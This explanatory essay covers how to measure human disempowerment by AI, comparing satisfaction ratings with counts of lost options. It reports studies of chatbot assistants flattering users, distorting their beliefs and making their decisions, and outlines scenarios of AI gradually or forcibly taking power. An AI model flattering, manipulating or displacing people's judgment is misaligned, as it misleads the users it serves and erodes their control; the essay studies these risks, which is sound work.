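# Measuring human disempowerment by AI: lost options versus reported satisfaction

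## What counts as disempowerment and how it can be measured

Disempowerment is a loss of people's ability to shape their own lives or the institutions they live under. A person who can no longer choose a doctor is disempowered, and so is a population whose votes no longer change what its government does. In research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, while AI systems make or steer the decisions that people once made. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, includes a case in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation.

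Asking people how a technology affects them may not reveal that they have lost options. They may still answer favorably because the new service is quicker or because they never used the options that went away. Detecting the loss requires a clear idea of what was lost, and then evidence other than reported satisfaction.

Development economists faced the problem long before AI researchers did. Kabeer (1999), in *Resources, Agency, Achievements*, defined women's empowerment as the process of gaining the ability to make strategic life choices after being denied it. Kabeer (2020), in *Three faces of agency in feminist economics*, explains that many choices aren't strategic because they follow the role society has already assigned to a person, and making them well doesn't change the balance of power. The person must also have been able to choose differently. Kabeer notes that women may not protest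 an injustice because protest would expose them to violence, or because they have absorbed their low status so thoroughly that they see no injustice. In both cases, an outsider may think they accept their situation.

Kabeer had in mind people who start with few choices and gain more, whereas the worry about AI is that people may lose choices they have now. Measuring that loss requires a baseline, which is the person's earlier option set. An option set is everything a person could actually choose at a given moment, whether or not they chose it.

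### Gradual disempowerment

In most older accounts of AI catastrophe, AI systems seize control suddenly. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) proposes a slower route. It argues that people influence large social systems explicitly, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly, because economies, cultures and states have needed human participation to function. An employer who needs workers, for example, must offer terms they will accept, whether or not any law requires it. On this account, as AI takes over human labour and thought, these systems need people less, so people's implicit influence fades, and their explicit influence weakens too.

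The process differs by domain. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated material comes to drive what spreads and what people believe. In politics, the state can come to function effectively through AI administration, with little need for democratic participation. All of this can happen without anyone seizing power or any single step looking alarming.

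*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment inside individual chatbot conversations and treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive. But it also describes how the first could lead to the second. If teams of people and AI produce work that departs from the values of human-only teams, but outcompete those teams on cost or capability, important work would drift away from human values.

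How bad disempowerment is depends partly on whether people could recover their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The paper also sketches a scale for effective human agency, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence, but acknowledges that a score does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. This gap is serious because a society in which a few executives direct the AI systems and everyone else has no say might score the same as one in which everybody has a modest say.

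The sociological objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and leave out the conflict and counter-mobilisation that large technological changes tend to provoke. Jedlička points out that people respond to a situation as they interpret it, and that their response can change the outcome. For example, customers who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* took gradual disempowerment to a general audience in October 2026, which is some sign that public reflection has already begun.

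The objection seems right as a criticism of any forecast that leaves out resistance. But if people act on how they see their situation, and they see it as improving while their options shrink, they have little reason to resist, and one of the main checks on disempowerment is missing. How much resistance to expect therefore depends partly on whether anyone can show people a loss they do not feel.

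### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

"Losing power" can mean several things, and a measure suited to one may miss another. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. The paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, but its definitions apply however the power is lost.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone, where power over a person means being able to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. An AI system that forced people to work towards its own goals would dominate them. Power over others is not always disempowering. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and assigns the positions, with the team's consent and for its good. Views differ on what separates the coach from a dominator. On one view, the power must be exercised for the benefit of those under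 it; on a more permissive view, they need only benefit in fact. Views also differ on whether domination requires interference. In the tradition of the political philosopher Philip Pettit, the ability to interfere is enough, so a person can be dominated for years without anyone giving an order.

Incapacitation is a loss of the power to do things, most importantly to build a good daily life. If AI systems acquired so many resources that people could no longer get food and shelter, those people would be incapacitated, even if no system told them what to do.

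Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales imagines humans keeping control of most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth might flourish and still have no say in nearly everything that happens. Bales grants that some would not call this disempowerment. Of the three forms, it is the most compatible with high reported satisfaction, because daily life could go on undisturbed.

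Tracking how powerful AI is becoming does not show whether people are losing power, for a reason Bales gives. Domination always has a loser, but one party can become more able to do things without making anyone else less able. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, for example, and the patients gain too. AI could likewise become far more capable without people becoming less so. People can also lose control without AI gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that disruption alone can take it away. For example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook stays hungry even though no rival has taken anything.

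Figures on AI adoption have the same weakness. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who all use AI to write all their code. They may have lost power, or AI may just be doing a great deal of useful work for them. The usage figure is the same in both cases, so the measurement has to start from what people can do.

### Satisfaction, structural and behavioural measures

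The available measures differ mainly in what they take as data.

A satisfaction measure is based on what people report, rate, choose or would pay for, using data such as survey answers, star ratings and purchases. Choices belong here because an ordinary choice shows only which of the offered options a person preferred and gives no information about options that nobody offered. These measures are cheap to collect, and people know a good deal about what they want. Their timing is a weakness as well as their scope. Anthropic, the AI company, found that users tended to view potentially disempowering conversations with its chatbot favourably in the moment.

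A structural measure covers what people could do. An analyst bases it on features of the system or situation, such as rules, prices, contracts, software permissions and lists of what is on offer, rather than on anyone's reports. *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, a World Bank paper (Alsop and Heinsohn, 2005), describes a farmer in India who wanted a loan for an irrigation system. The farmer could not read, and the lender required 20 completed forms, all of his land as collateral and a lawyer to verify his title to it. An analyst could find all of these requirements in the lender's procedures without asking the farmer how he felt.

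The same paper describes a woman in Benin who chose to send her daughters to school. No law stopped her, but her husband opposed it and the school staff discouraged her. A structural measure that looked only at formal rules would have missed these obstacles and counted school as an open option. Ignorance can also make an option nearly useless. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes a hypothetical AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. A naive count would credit that person with almost unlimited options, but in practice they have hardly any.

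A behavioural measure records whether people succeed when they try to choose, refuse, leave or reverse course, how long they take, and where they give up. For people who are supposed to supervise AI decisions, the forum post suggests sending them some decisions they ought to reject and counting how many they approve. A high count suggests that they are rubber-stamping. A reader commented under the post that supervisors can also fail for institutional reasons, such as fear of liability if they respond to a problem. The test would catch only some of these failures, and the count alone would not show whether a supervisor missed the error or was afraid to report it.

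Behavioural evidence has a more basic limit: researchers seldom observe people making decisions. J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, lists the alternatives in its guide to measuring women's and girls' empowerment: ask people about past decisions, try to observe a real choice, or assume that certain outcomes are good proxies for the ability to choose. If nobody tries to leave a service, there are also no attempts to record, and this may be because nobody wants to leave or because everyone knows that trying is hopeless.

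Alsop and Heinsohn's scheme helps with that ambiguity. They define empowerment as the capacity to make effective choices, and they assess it by asking whether a choice exists, whether the person uses it, and whether using it brings the desired result. For the mother in Benin, the questions are whether there is a school, whether she decides to send her daughter, and whether the daughter attends. The first is structural and the other two are behavioural. If the school exists and the mother wants to use it but the daughter does not attend, the obstacle lies somewhere between the option and the result. The same distinction applies to institutions, for which *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends tracking how many humans remain in decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision.

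### A patient, an assistant and twelve clinics

In an invented example, a patient lives in a town with 12 clinics and could once book any of them directly. The patient now uses an AI assistant, which proposes 3 clinics, all of which take bookings only through the assistant. Of the other 9, only 2 still accept direct bookings, and the patient cannot book the remaining 7. The patient used to rate the experience of getting an appointment 7 out of 10 and now rates it 9.

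| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics that exist | 12 | 12 |
| Clinics the patient can reach by any route | 12 | 5 |
| Clinics the assistant shows | no assistant | 3 |
| Clinics the patient can reach without the assistant | 12 | 2 |
| Reported satisfaction, out of 10 | 7 | 9 |

Has this patient been disempowered, and which measure would tell us?

The satisfaction score points to an improvement. The result of a structural measure depends heavily on what the analyst counts. The number of clinics in town has not changed, but the number within the patient's reach has fallen by 7, or 58 per cent. If the concern is dependence on the assistant, the relevant fall is from 12 to 2. There is no behavioural evidence yet, but a researcher could collect some by asking a group of patients to book one of the 2 clinics that the assistant does not show and recording how many succeed.

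A smaller option set is also not enough by itself to show disempowerment. Chin and colleagues stress that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A patient who wants to see a competent doctor this week may have more control than before, while one who wants to keep seeing a particular doctor at one of the 7 unreachable clinics has lost the option they cared about. In Kabeer's terms, it also matters whether choosing a clinic is a routine errand or determines the course of an illness.

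Bales's three forms of disempowerment also apply to the example to different degrees. The patient can still get treatment, so there is little incapacitation. Domination is harder to rule out, because the assistant controls access to 3 of the 5 clinics left and could steer the patient even if it never does. The assistant might be like the honourable coach if the patient agreed to the arrangement, benefits from it and can get out of it. As for disenfranchisement, one patient's bookings do not shape civilisation. But if patients had no part in the decision to change how the town's clinics take bookings, they have lost some influence over an institution they live under, even if their appointments have become more pleasant.

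## What satisfaction measures record and what they miss

The patient whose rating rose from 7 to 9 answered honestly, and the higher rating shows that getting an appointment has become easier. But over the same period, the patient lost access to 7 of the 12 clinics. Satisfaction measures are built in different ways, so they miss this loss for slightly different reasons.

### From answers and choices to a welfare score

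Ratings are the simplest measure of satisfaction. A company averages its users' star ratings, or calculates the share of thumbs-up responses, and tracks the result over time. People who gave up on the service are mostly missing from these figures. Those who stayed rate what they received, such as an appointment, so their ratings don't record the options they lost.

Measuring satisfaction from repeated choices requires more theory. If the patient books clinic A when clinic B was also available, an economist infers that the patient prefers A. If enough of these choices are consistent with one another, the economist can give each clinic a number, called its utility, such that the patient always picks the available clinic with the highest number. Technology companies use a rougher version of this method, treating return visits as a sign of value. Neither method records the 7 clinics that the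 patient can no longer book.

Willingness to pay measures the benefit of a service in money. The analyst finds the most that each person would pay for the service, subtracts the price, and adds up the differences. This surplus can rise when people lose options. Suppose that when all 12 clinics took direct bookings, the assistant was only a convenience, and the patient would pay up to £10 a month for it. At a price of £4, the surplus was £6. Now the patient can reach 5 clinics with the assistant and only 2 without it, so the patient might pay £30 to keep it, and the surplus rises to £26. An economist could avoid the mistake by asking what the patient would pay to have the old arrangement back, but somebody must first notice that it has gone. Estimates of what people would pay to keep social media raise a similar problem.

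Life-satisfaction questions are the broadest satisfaction measure. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and average the answers. Governments can compare policies by the points they add. The UK Treasury's 2021 wellbeing guidance values one extra point, for one person for one year, at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. The answers could reflect a loss that no product rating covers, but losing a few clinics would hardly change the average. People also tend to judge their lives against what they have come to expect, so a loss they are used to may not lower their answers.

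### How ratings train AI assistants

For most products, ratings come after the design. With AI assistants they are part of the manufacturing process. A developer first trains a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tunes it, in part on human comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such picks the developer trains a preference model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and produces a score. In the standard formulation, the scores r(A) and r(B) predict which answer a person will pick:

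P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the preference model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will pick either one. If one answer leads by 1 point, its chance is 73 per cent, and if it leads by 2 points, its chance is 88 per cent. The developer trains the preference model until its predictions fit the picks people made, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher.

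People usually make these comparisons before acting on either answer. *Who's in Charge?* notes that most of the data therefore captures short-term preferences, and that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes answers less accurate. Developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written principles, so human ratings are no longer the only influence. But if ratings rise when an assistant takes over people's judgment, training on this flawed measure could teach assistants to do so more often.

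### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The largest body of evidence on this comes from the same paper, *Who's in Charge?*, which a team led by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic released in January 2026. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an AI assistant might wrongly persuade them that the forest is degraded scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above a landscape they care about, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

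This definition of disempowerment differs from losing options. The researchers hold that a prisoner can be empowered by understanding the situation and acting on their own values within it. They also don't count a lost skill as disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost nothing that matters under this definition.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the team mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was the kind that could distort beliefs, judgments or actions. A doctor has similar potential influence over every patient, and whether it does harm depends on how the doctor uses it. The team called disempowerment "actualized" when the transcript showed signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had drafted.

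The sample was about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe" on the three distortions and on four conditions that might make them more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI.

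To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. In a separate check, the small model threw out about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full classifier rated moderate or severe for distortion. Given both results, the rates are best read as rough estimates.

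Severe disempowerment potential was rare. The most common form, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at a volume of 100 million daily conversations. According to Anthropic's summary, mild cases of each distortion appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

The average also hides large differences between topics. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. It appeared in below 1 per cent of conversations about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. An assistant used mostly for coding could therefore seem almost harmless on average even if it often took over users' decisions about their marriages.

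Most of these users asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to a partner, and they usually accepted the answer. When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing too readily with what they already suspected. It made things up much less often.

### How users rated those conversations

Claude's users can rate conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the team classified more than 500,000 conversations rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table shows these ratings beside the rates from the December sample. "Baseline" is the share of all rated conversations that received a thumbs-up.

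| What was distorted | Severe potential | Actualized | Ratings with moderate or severe potential | Ratings when actualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 | above baseline | above baseline |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | none detected | above baseline | below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 | above baseline | below baseline |

Users gave better-than-average ratings to conversations that could lead them astray, even when they had apparently come to believe something false. But they rated Claude lower when they had acted against their own values. Satisfaction measures seem to record a bad outcome only when the person recognises it.

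That reading is probably right, but the last column of the table supports it less than it seems to. The classifier often identified actualized action distortion by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. It identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from people who are pleased. The method therefore partly sorted users by satisfaction before anyone looked at the ratings. The result for value judgments is the weakest, because the team found no actualized case in the December sample and had no confirmed example to check that classifier against.

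The ratings for potential do not have this flaw, but raters chose themselves, and people tend to rate conversations that went unusually well or badly. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a reply that left the decision with them. Someone in distress might press thumbs-up for any answer that was kind. However, the pattern held in every subject area, so generous ratings of relationship advice can't be the whole explanation.

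*Who's in Charge?* also tested whether a preference model would pass this tendency on to an assistant. The team generated 3,600 invented conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which replies supported disempowerment. The team then used best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of N replies the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the preference model rewards. If the preference model rewarded disempowerment, the share of disempowering replies should have risen as N grew to 32.

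The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, barely changed disempowerment in either direction, whereas the raw thumbs data would suggest an increase. This is some reassurance about training, although the prompts were artificial and the judging was noisy.

One published example shows how hard the replies were to judge. An overwhelmed user who had a report due and had not eaten by one in the afternoon asked the assistant to just decide what they should do. Both replies advised eating first and then working on the report. The one that gave orders scored 0.84, while the one that added that the user knew their own situation best scored −0.14. If the scores follow the standard formula, people would choose the orders about 73 per cent of the time. It is not obvious that this choice would be wrong, or that a hungry person who gets a direct answer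 has lost any power. The researchers acknowledge that their judging model sometimes scored replies with identical advice differently solely because of such phrases.

This work does not count options, and the team leaves the narrowing of people's available actions to future research. The patient in the town with 12 clinics could hold true beliefs, judge by their own values and act on them, and still find 7 clinics closed to them. The findings are good evidence that ratings can mislead, but they do not show that counting options would work any better.

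### Experiments with flattering answers

An experiment can provide the missing comparison, because researchers randomly assign which kind of answer each person gets. Several teams have run such experiments with sycophantic assistants since 2025, and their results conflict less than they first appear to.

The best-known experiments suggest that people like flattery and are worse off for it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Some of this preference may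 be dislike of criticism, because the other assistant told people they had behaved badly. The experiment had no neutral version because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, then choose which one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to cite objective advice.

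Users do not always prefer more flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary assistant with two instructed to flatter and one instructed to put accuracy first. Users found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they liked the flattering ones no better than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people enjoyed an assistant less and thought it less useful when it was more sycophantic than usual. Most likely, people want a certain amount of agreement and today's assistants already provide it.

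Satisfaction ratings may be a poor guide to accuracy. When Naveed and Fain tested their assistants on factual questions and pressed them to change their answers, the accurate assistant was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent and the most flattering one 9 per cent. Yet users' satisfaction did not differ detectably between the ordinary and most flattering assistants. These users had discussed policy questions or got help with emails, so they may never have encountered the errors. But people who ask an assistant for advice because they do not know the answer are usually in the same position.

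The effect of sycophancy on judgment is more disputed. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model the danger with a perfectly rational learner who tells a chatbot their hypothesis. An unbiased chatbot would reply with examples drawn from the real pattern, and the learner would approach the truth over time. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws examples that fit the hypothesis. The learner takes them for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the new example. Averaged over many learners, the probabilities end up exactly where they started, so the group learns nothing. But each learner becomes surer of their initial guess because the examples keep confirming it.

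In a test of this, 557 people tried to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "goes up by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 will take it as confirmation, because that sequence fits both rules. Of the people who saw random even sequences, 29.5 per cent found the rule. Only 5.9 per cent of those using an unmodified GPT-5.1 found it, yet their confidence rose. Of those using an assistant told to be warm and admiring, with no instructions about examples, 11.8 per cent found it, which weakly suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise.

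Conlon and Schwardmann obtained nearly the opposite result with 1,500 people and 30 decision tasks, from investing to charitable giving. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some talked to an assistant and others did not. The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, being 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet it moved choices away from those leanings, narrowing the gap between people with opposing leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that the gap would widen. An even more flattering version of the assistant reduced the benefit but did not reverse it.

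Both results can be true. In the number game, the chatbot's examples were the only evidence people had, so a biased selection badly misled them. In the decision tasks, the assistant supplied enough information that participants had overlooked to help them despite its flattery. Only the decision study compared people who used AI with people who did not, so it is better evidence of whether an assistant helps overall.

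People's confidence rose in both experiments, whether the assistant had improved their answers or kept them from finding the right one. A researcher who had collected only their reports could not have told the two situations apart.

Satisfaction can also fall when nobody has lost an option. In a three-week trial of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent no less time with other people. Their friends and families were as available as before, but seemed less rewarding in comparison with an assistant that always seemed to understand them.

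### Adaptive preferences

People's standards went up in that trial, but philosophers and economists have worried more about standards going down. An adaptive preference is a want that has shrunk to fit what is available. The standard example, used in Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), is Aesop's fox, which cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. On Elster's account, the fox doesn't choose to stop wanting the grapes or notice the change. It stops wanting them because they are out of reach, not because it has learned anything about how they taste.

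Amartya Sen made this problem part of welfare economics. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, though widows in India were typically more deprived in health and nutrition. A government that allocated medical care according to these complaints would have given nearly all of it to the men.

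A satisfaction score can rise even when a person gets less. Suppose a patient wanted five things from a clinic, including a particular doctor and a choice of hospital, and got four of them. A new arrangement provides only three, leaving two wants unmet instead of one. After a year the patient no longer thinks about the doctor or the hospital and wants only the three things the clinic provides, so satisfaction is higher than it was before the change. Where a system influences what people want, as recommender systems may, its operator could raise satisfaction this way without improving anything.

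The reply is that lowering one's wants is often sensible. A 45-year-old runner who stops wanting an Olympic medal is not a victim. Stoics and Buddhists have recommended the practice for more than two thousand years, and Elster distinguishes it from sour grapes because these people change their desires deliberately. Donald Bruckner goes further in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), arguing that even a want that adapted without the person noticing can give them good reason to act on it, if they would endorse it on reflection.

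Analysts can also apply the label of adaptation too freely. Many disabled people report that their lives go well, and outsiders sometimes attribute this to adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes objects in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that these outsiders assume a disabled life is worse when they should have to prove it. An analyst who treats every contented answer as adaptation makes the theory impossible to refute and disregards what the people it is meant to protect say about their own lives.

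Whether a person whose wants have shrunk has been wronged, or even harmed, depends on how the change came about and whether they would stand by it once they knew. Elster suggests that a merely adaptive preference tends to reverse when the option returns, whereas one based on experience of both alternatives tends to last. A researcher could tell the patient which clinics had dropped out of reach, reopen direct booking at all 7 for a few months, and see whether the patient went back to the old doctor. If so, the patient had a want that the rating of 9 did not show. A patient who stayed put might be content or might just be used to the assistant, and the researcher would need to ask why. The test is possible only if someone has kept a list of the clinics the patient could once book.

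## Counting options and weighting them by quality and variety

An analyst who has a list of the clinics the patient could once book can subtract to find how many options were lost. The patient had 12 and now has 5. The count requires no survey, and it stays at 5 however content the patient becomes. But it weights every clinic equally, which few patients would do. Economists and philosophers have argued for more than three decades about whether a count can measure freedom of choice and, if it can't, what to add to it.

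### Three axioms that lead to counting

The cardinality rule is that one option set gives more freedom than another if it has more members. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived it from three axioms, or conditions that a ranking of option sets by freedom should meet:

1. No choice: any two sets with a single option give equal freedom. Someone who can only take the train is no freer than someone who can only take the bus.
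2. Some choice: two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change how they rank.

The proof swaps one option at a time. For any four options a, b, c and d, {a} ties with {c} by the no-choice axiom. By independence, adding b to both preserves the tie, so {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Similarly, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, which means any two pairs of options give the same freedom. Further swaps extend this to larger sets of equal size.

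Larger sets also rank above smaller ones. The some-choice axiom ranks {a, b} above {a}. Adding c to both sets preserves the ranking, so {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}. Any three options therefore rank above any two, because all pairs tie. The same step works at every size, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

Pattanaik and Xu derived the rule of counting options from axioms they considered plausible, but they called the rule a "naive principle". Anyone who finds counting too crude has to reject at least one of those axioms.

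In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the economist Foster (2010) loosened the axioms one at a time to find out which is responsible for the counting result. If adding a second option only has to leave freedom no lower, and independence covers adding options but not removing them, the remaining rules count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. With a ceiling of 5, the patient's fall from 12 clinics to 5 would not change measured freedom, but a fall to 2 would reduce it. All these rules still treat options as interchangeable, because the no-choice axiom does. Foster interprets counting as what remains when an analyst knows nothing about the quality of the options.

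Philosophers disagree about whether to keep the no-choice axiom. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, regards it as close to certain, since a person with one option has no choice to make, however good the option is. Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that the axioms cause trouble because they confuse freedom of choice with freedom to act. A person whose only possible act is to walk out of a burning building has no freedom of choice, but is free to leave.

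### Red trains, blue trains and useless options

One commuter can take a blue train or a red train to work, and another can take a blue train or a bus. Each has two options, so under the cardinality rule they are equally free. Most people would say that the second commuter has more choice, and only the second commuter could still get to work if the railway closed.

The tie follows from the axioms. A red train alone ties with a bus alone, and independence requires that adding a blue train to both preserve the tie. Independence is the weak point, because a blue train adds very little to a red train but a good deal to a bus.

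The example also shows that a count depends on how finely the options are divided. A booking service could double the number of options a patient has by listing a clinic's morning and afternoon sessions separately. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter tried to make the division objective. As Cote explains, Carter divides space and time into a grid, counts the bodily movements a person could make, and gives each movement more weight the further its foreseeable effects extend. Clapping your hands, for example, counts for more if it would set off an avalanche. This method keeps anyone's values out of the count. But booking a heart specialist takes much the same movements as booking a foot specialist, and a patient could care a great deal about the difference.

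A separate problem is that useless options raise the count. A seat on a coach with no brakes would take the second commuter from 2 options to 3. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a filter, which Cote also describes. Under it, a new option adds freedom only if a rational person could prefer it to everything already in the set. The coach fails this test, whereas a bus would pass for someone who has only trains. The filter seems right for the coach, but in harder cases somebody has to decide what a rational person could want, and outsiders have often been wrong about that.

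### Measuring quality and variety

Economists usually value a set of options by its best member, a method called indirect utility. If u(x) is how much a person values option x, the value of set A is the largest u(x) in A. The brakeless coach now adds nothing, and neither does any other option the person would not pick. Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who most wants to be a civil engineer. By indirect utility, she is equally well off whether her society permits her no other career or lets her choose engineering from among many.

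Indirect utility has a serious defect as a measure of disempowerment because it depends on what the person wants now. It shows no loss if the patient has come to like one of the 5 remaining clinics best. Adopting it to improve on counting options therefore brings back the problem of adaptive preferences.

Some economists combine quality and number, either by ranking sets by their best option and using the count to break ties, or by doing the reverse. A set containing only a person's favourite ranks above a set containing their second and third choices if quality comes first, but below it if number does. A more cautious rule ranks two sets only when quality and number agree. Foster reports that with five options, this rule leaves only about 10 per cent of comparisons undecided.

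Variety is harder to measure. The simplest approach is to sort options into kinds and count the kinds, so that a blue train and a red train count once. A more refined rule would credit each new option by how much it differs from the most similar option already there, but Cote reports a proof by the philosopher Martin van Hees that such a rule leads to a contradiction with as few as four options.

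For example, suppose trains leave at 1, 2, 3 and 4 o'clock, and we measure how different two trains are by the time between their departures.

- {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} share the 2 and 4 o'clock trains. The remaining train in each set leaves one hour from its nearest neighbour, so the sets tie.
- {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3} share the 2 and 3 o'clock trains. Again the remaining train is one hour from its nearest neighbour, so these sets tie too.
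- {1, 2, 4} should therefore tie with {1, 2, 3}. But they share the 1 and 2 o'clock trains, and 4 o'clock is two hours from its nearest neighbour while 3 o'clock is only one, so {1, 2, 4} wins.

Variety can still matter to freedom, but an analyst who gives credit for it one option at a time may get different results depending on the order in which the options are compared. It is safer to define the kinds of options in advance and publish the list.

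### Preferences a person might come to have

Options that a person does not choose can be valuable because people don't know in advance what they will want. The economist David Kreps formalized this idea in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). Someone choosing a restaurant today for dinner tomorrow may not know whether they will feel like meat or fish. They might prefer a menu with both to a menu with just one of them, even though they will eat only one dish.

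Kreps showed that a person's ranking of menus follows this pattern if it meets two conditions. Extra dishes never make a menu worse, and dishes that add nothing to a menu still add nothing after the menu grows. The value of a menu A is then a sum over the tastes s that the person might have tomorrow:

V(A) = Σₛ (the largest u(x, s) among the dishes x in A)

Foster's effective freedom uses the same idea but doesn't take into account how likely each taste is. Set A gives at least as much freedom as set B if A's best option is at least as good as B's under every preference the person might come to have. A gives more freedom if its best option is also strictly better under at least one of those preferences. Foster imagines a film fan who wants dancing and no fighting on some nights, and fighting and no dancing on others. On either kind of night, the fan can pick a better film from a pair made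 up of the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting than from a pair of mixed films. The first pair therefore gives more freedom, although counting options would rate the pairs equal because each contains two films.

The table compares four rules for a commuter who prefers trains today, might come to prefer buses, doesn't care about colour and would never want the coach with no brakes. Each cell shows which set offers more freedom.

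| Sets compared | Counting | Best option today | Number of kinds | Effective freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and red trains, or blue train and bus | tie | tie | train and bus | train and bus |
| Blue train, or blue train and coach | train and coach | tie | train and coach | tie |
| Blue train, or bus and coach | bus and coach | blue train | bus and coach | no ranking |

Effective freedom gives the intuitive answer in the first two comparisons. It gives no answer in the last, because the train is better under one preference and the bus under the other. Kenneth Arrow thought a useful measure must rank every pair of sets, and proposed attaching probabilities to the preferences. Suppose a patient values ordinary care at 10 and has a 5 per cent chance of developing a heart condition. If the condition develops, a heart clinic would be worth 100 to the patient and ordinary care still 10.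 The set is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5 with the clinic and 10 without it. Removing the clinic therefore counts as a loss, even though the patient never wanted one. The weakness of this measure is that both the probabilities and the values may be guesses.

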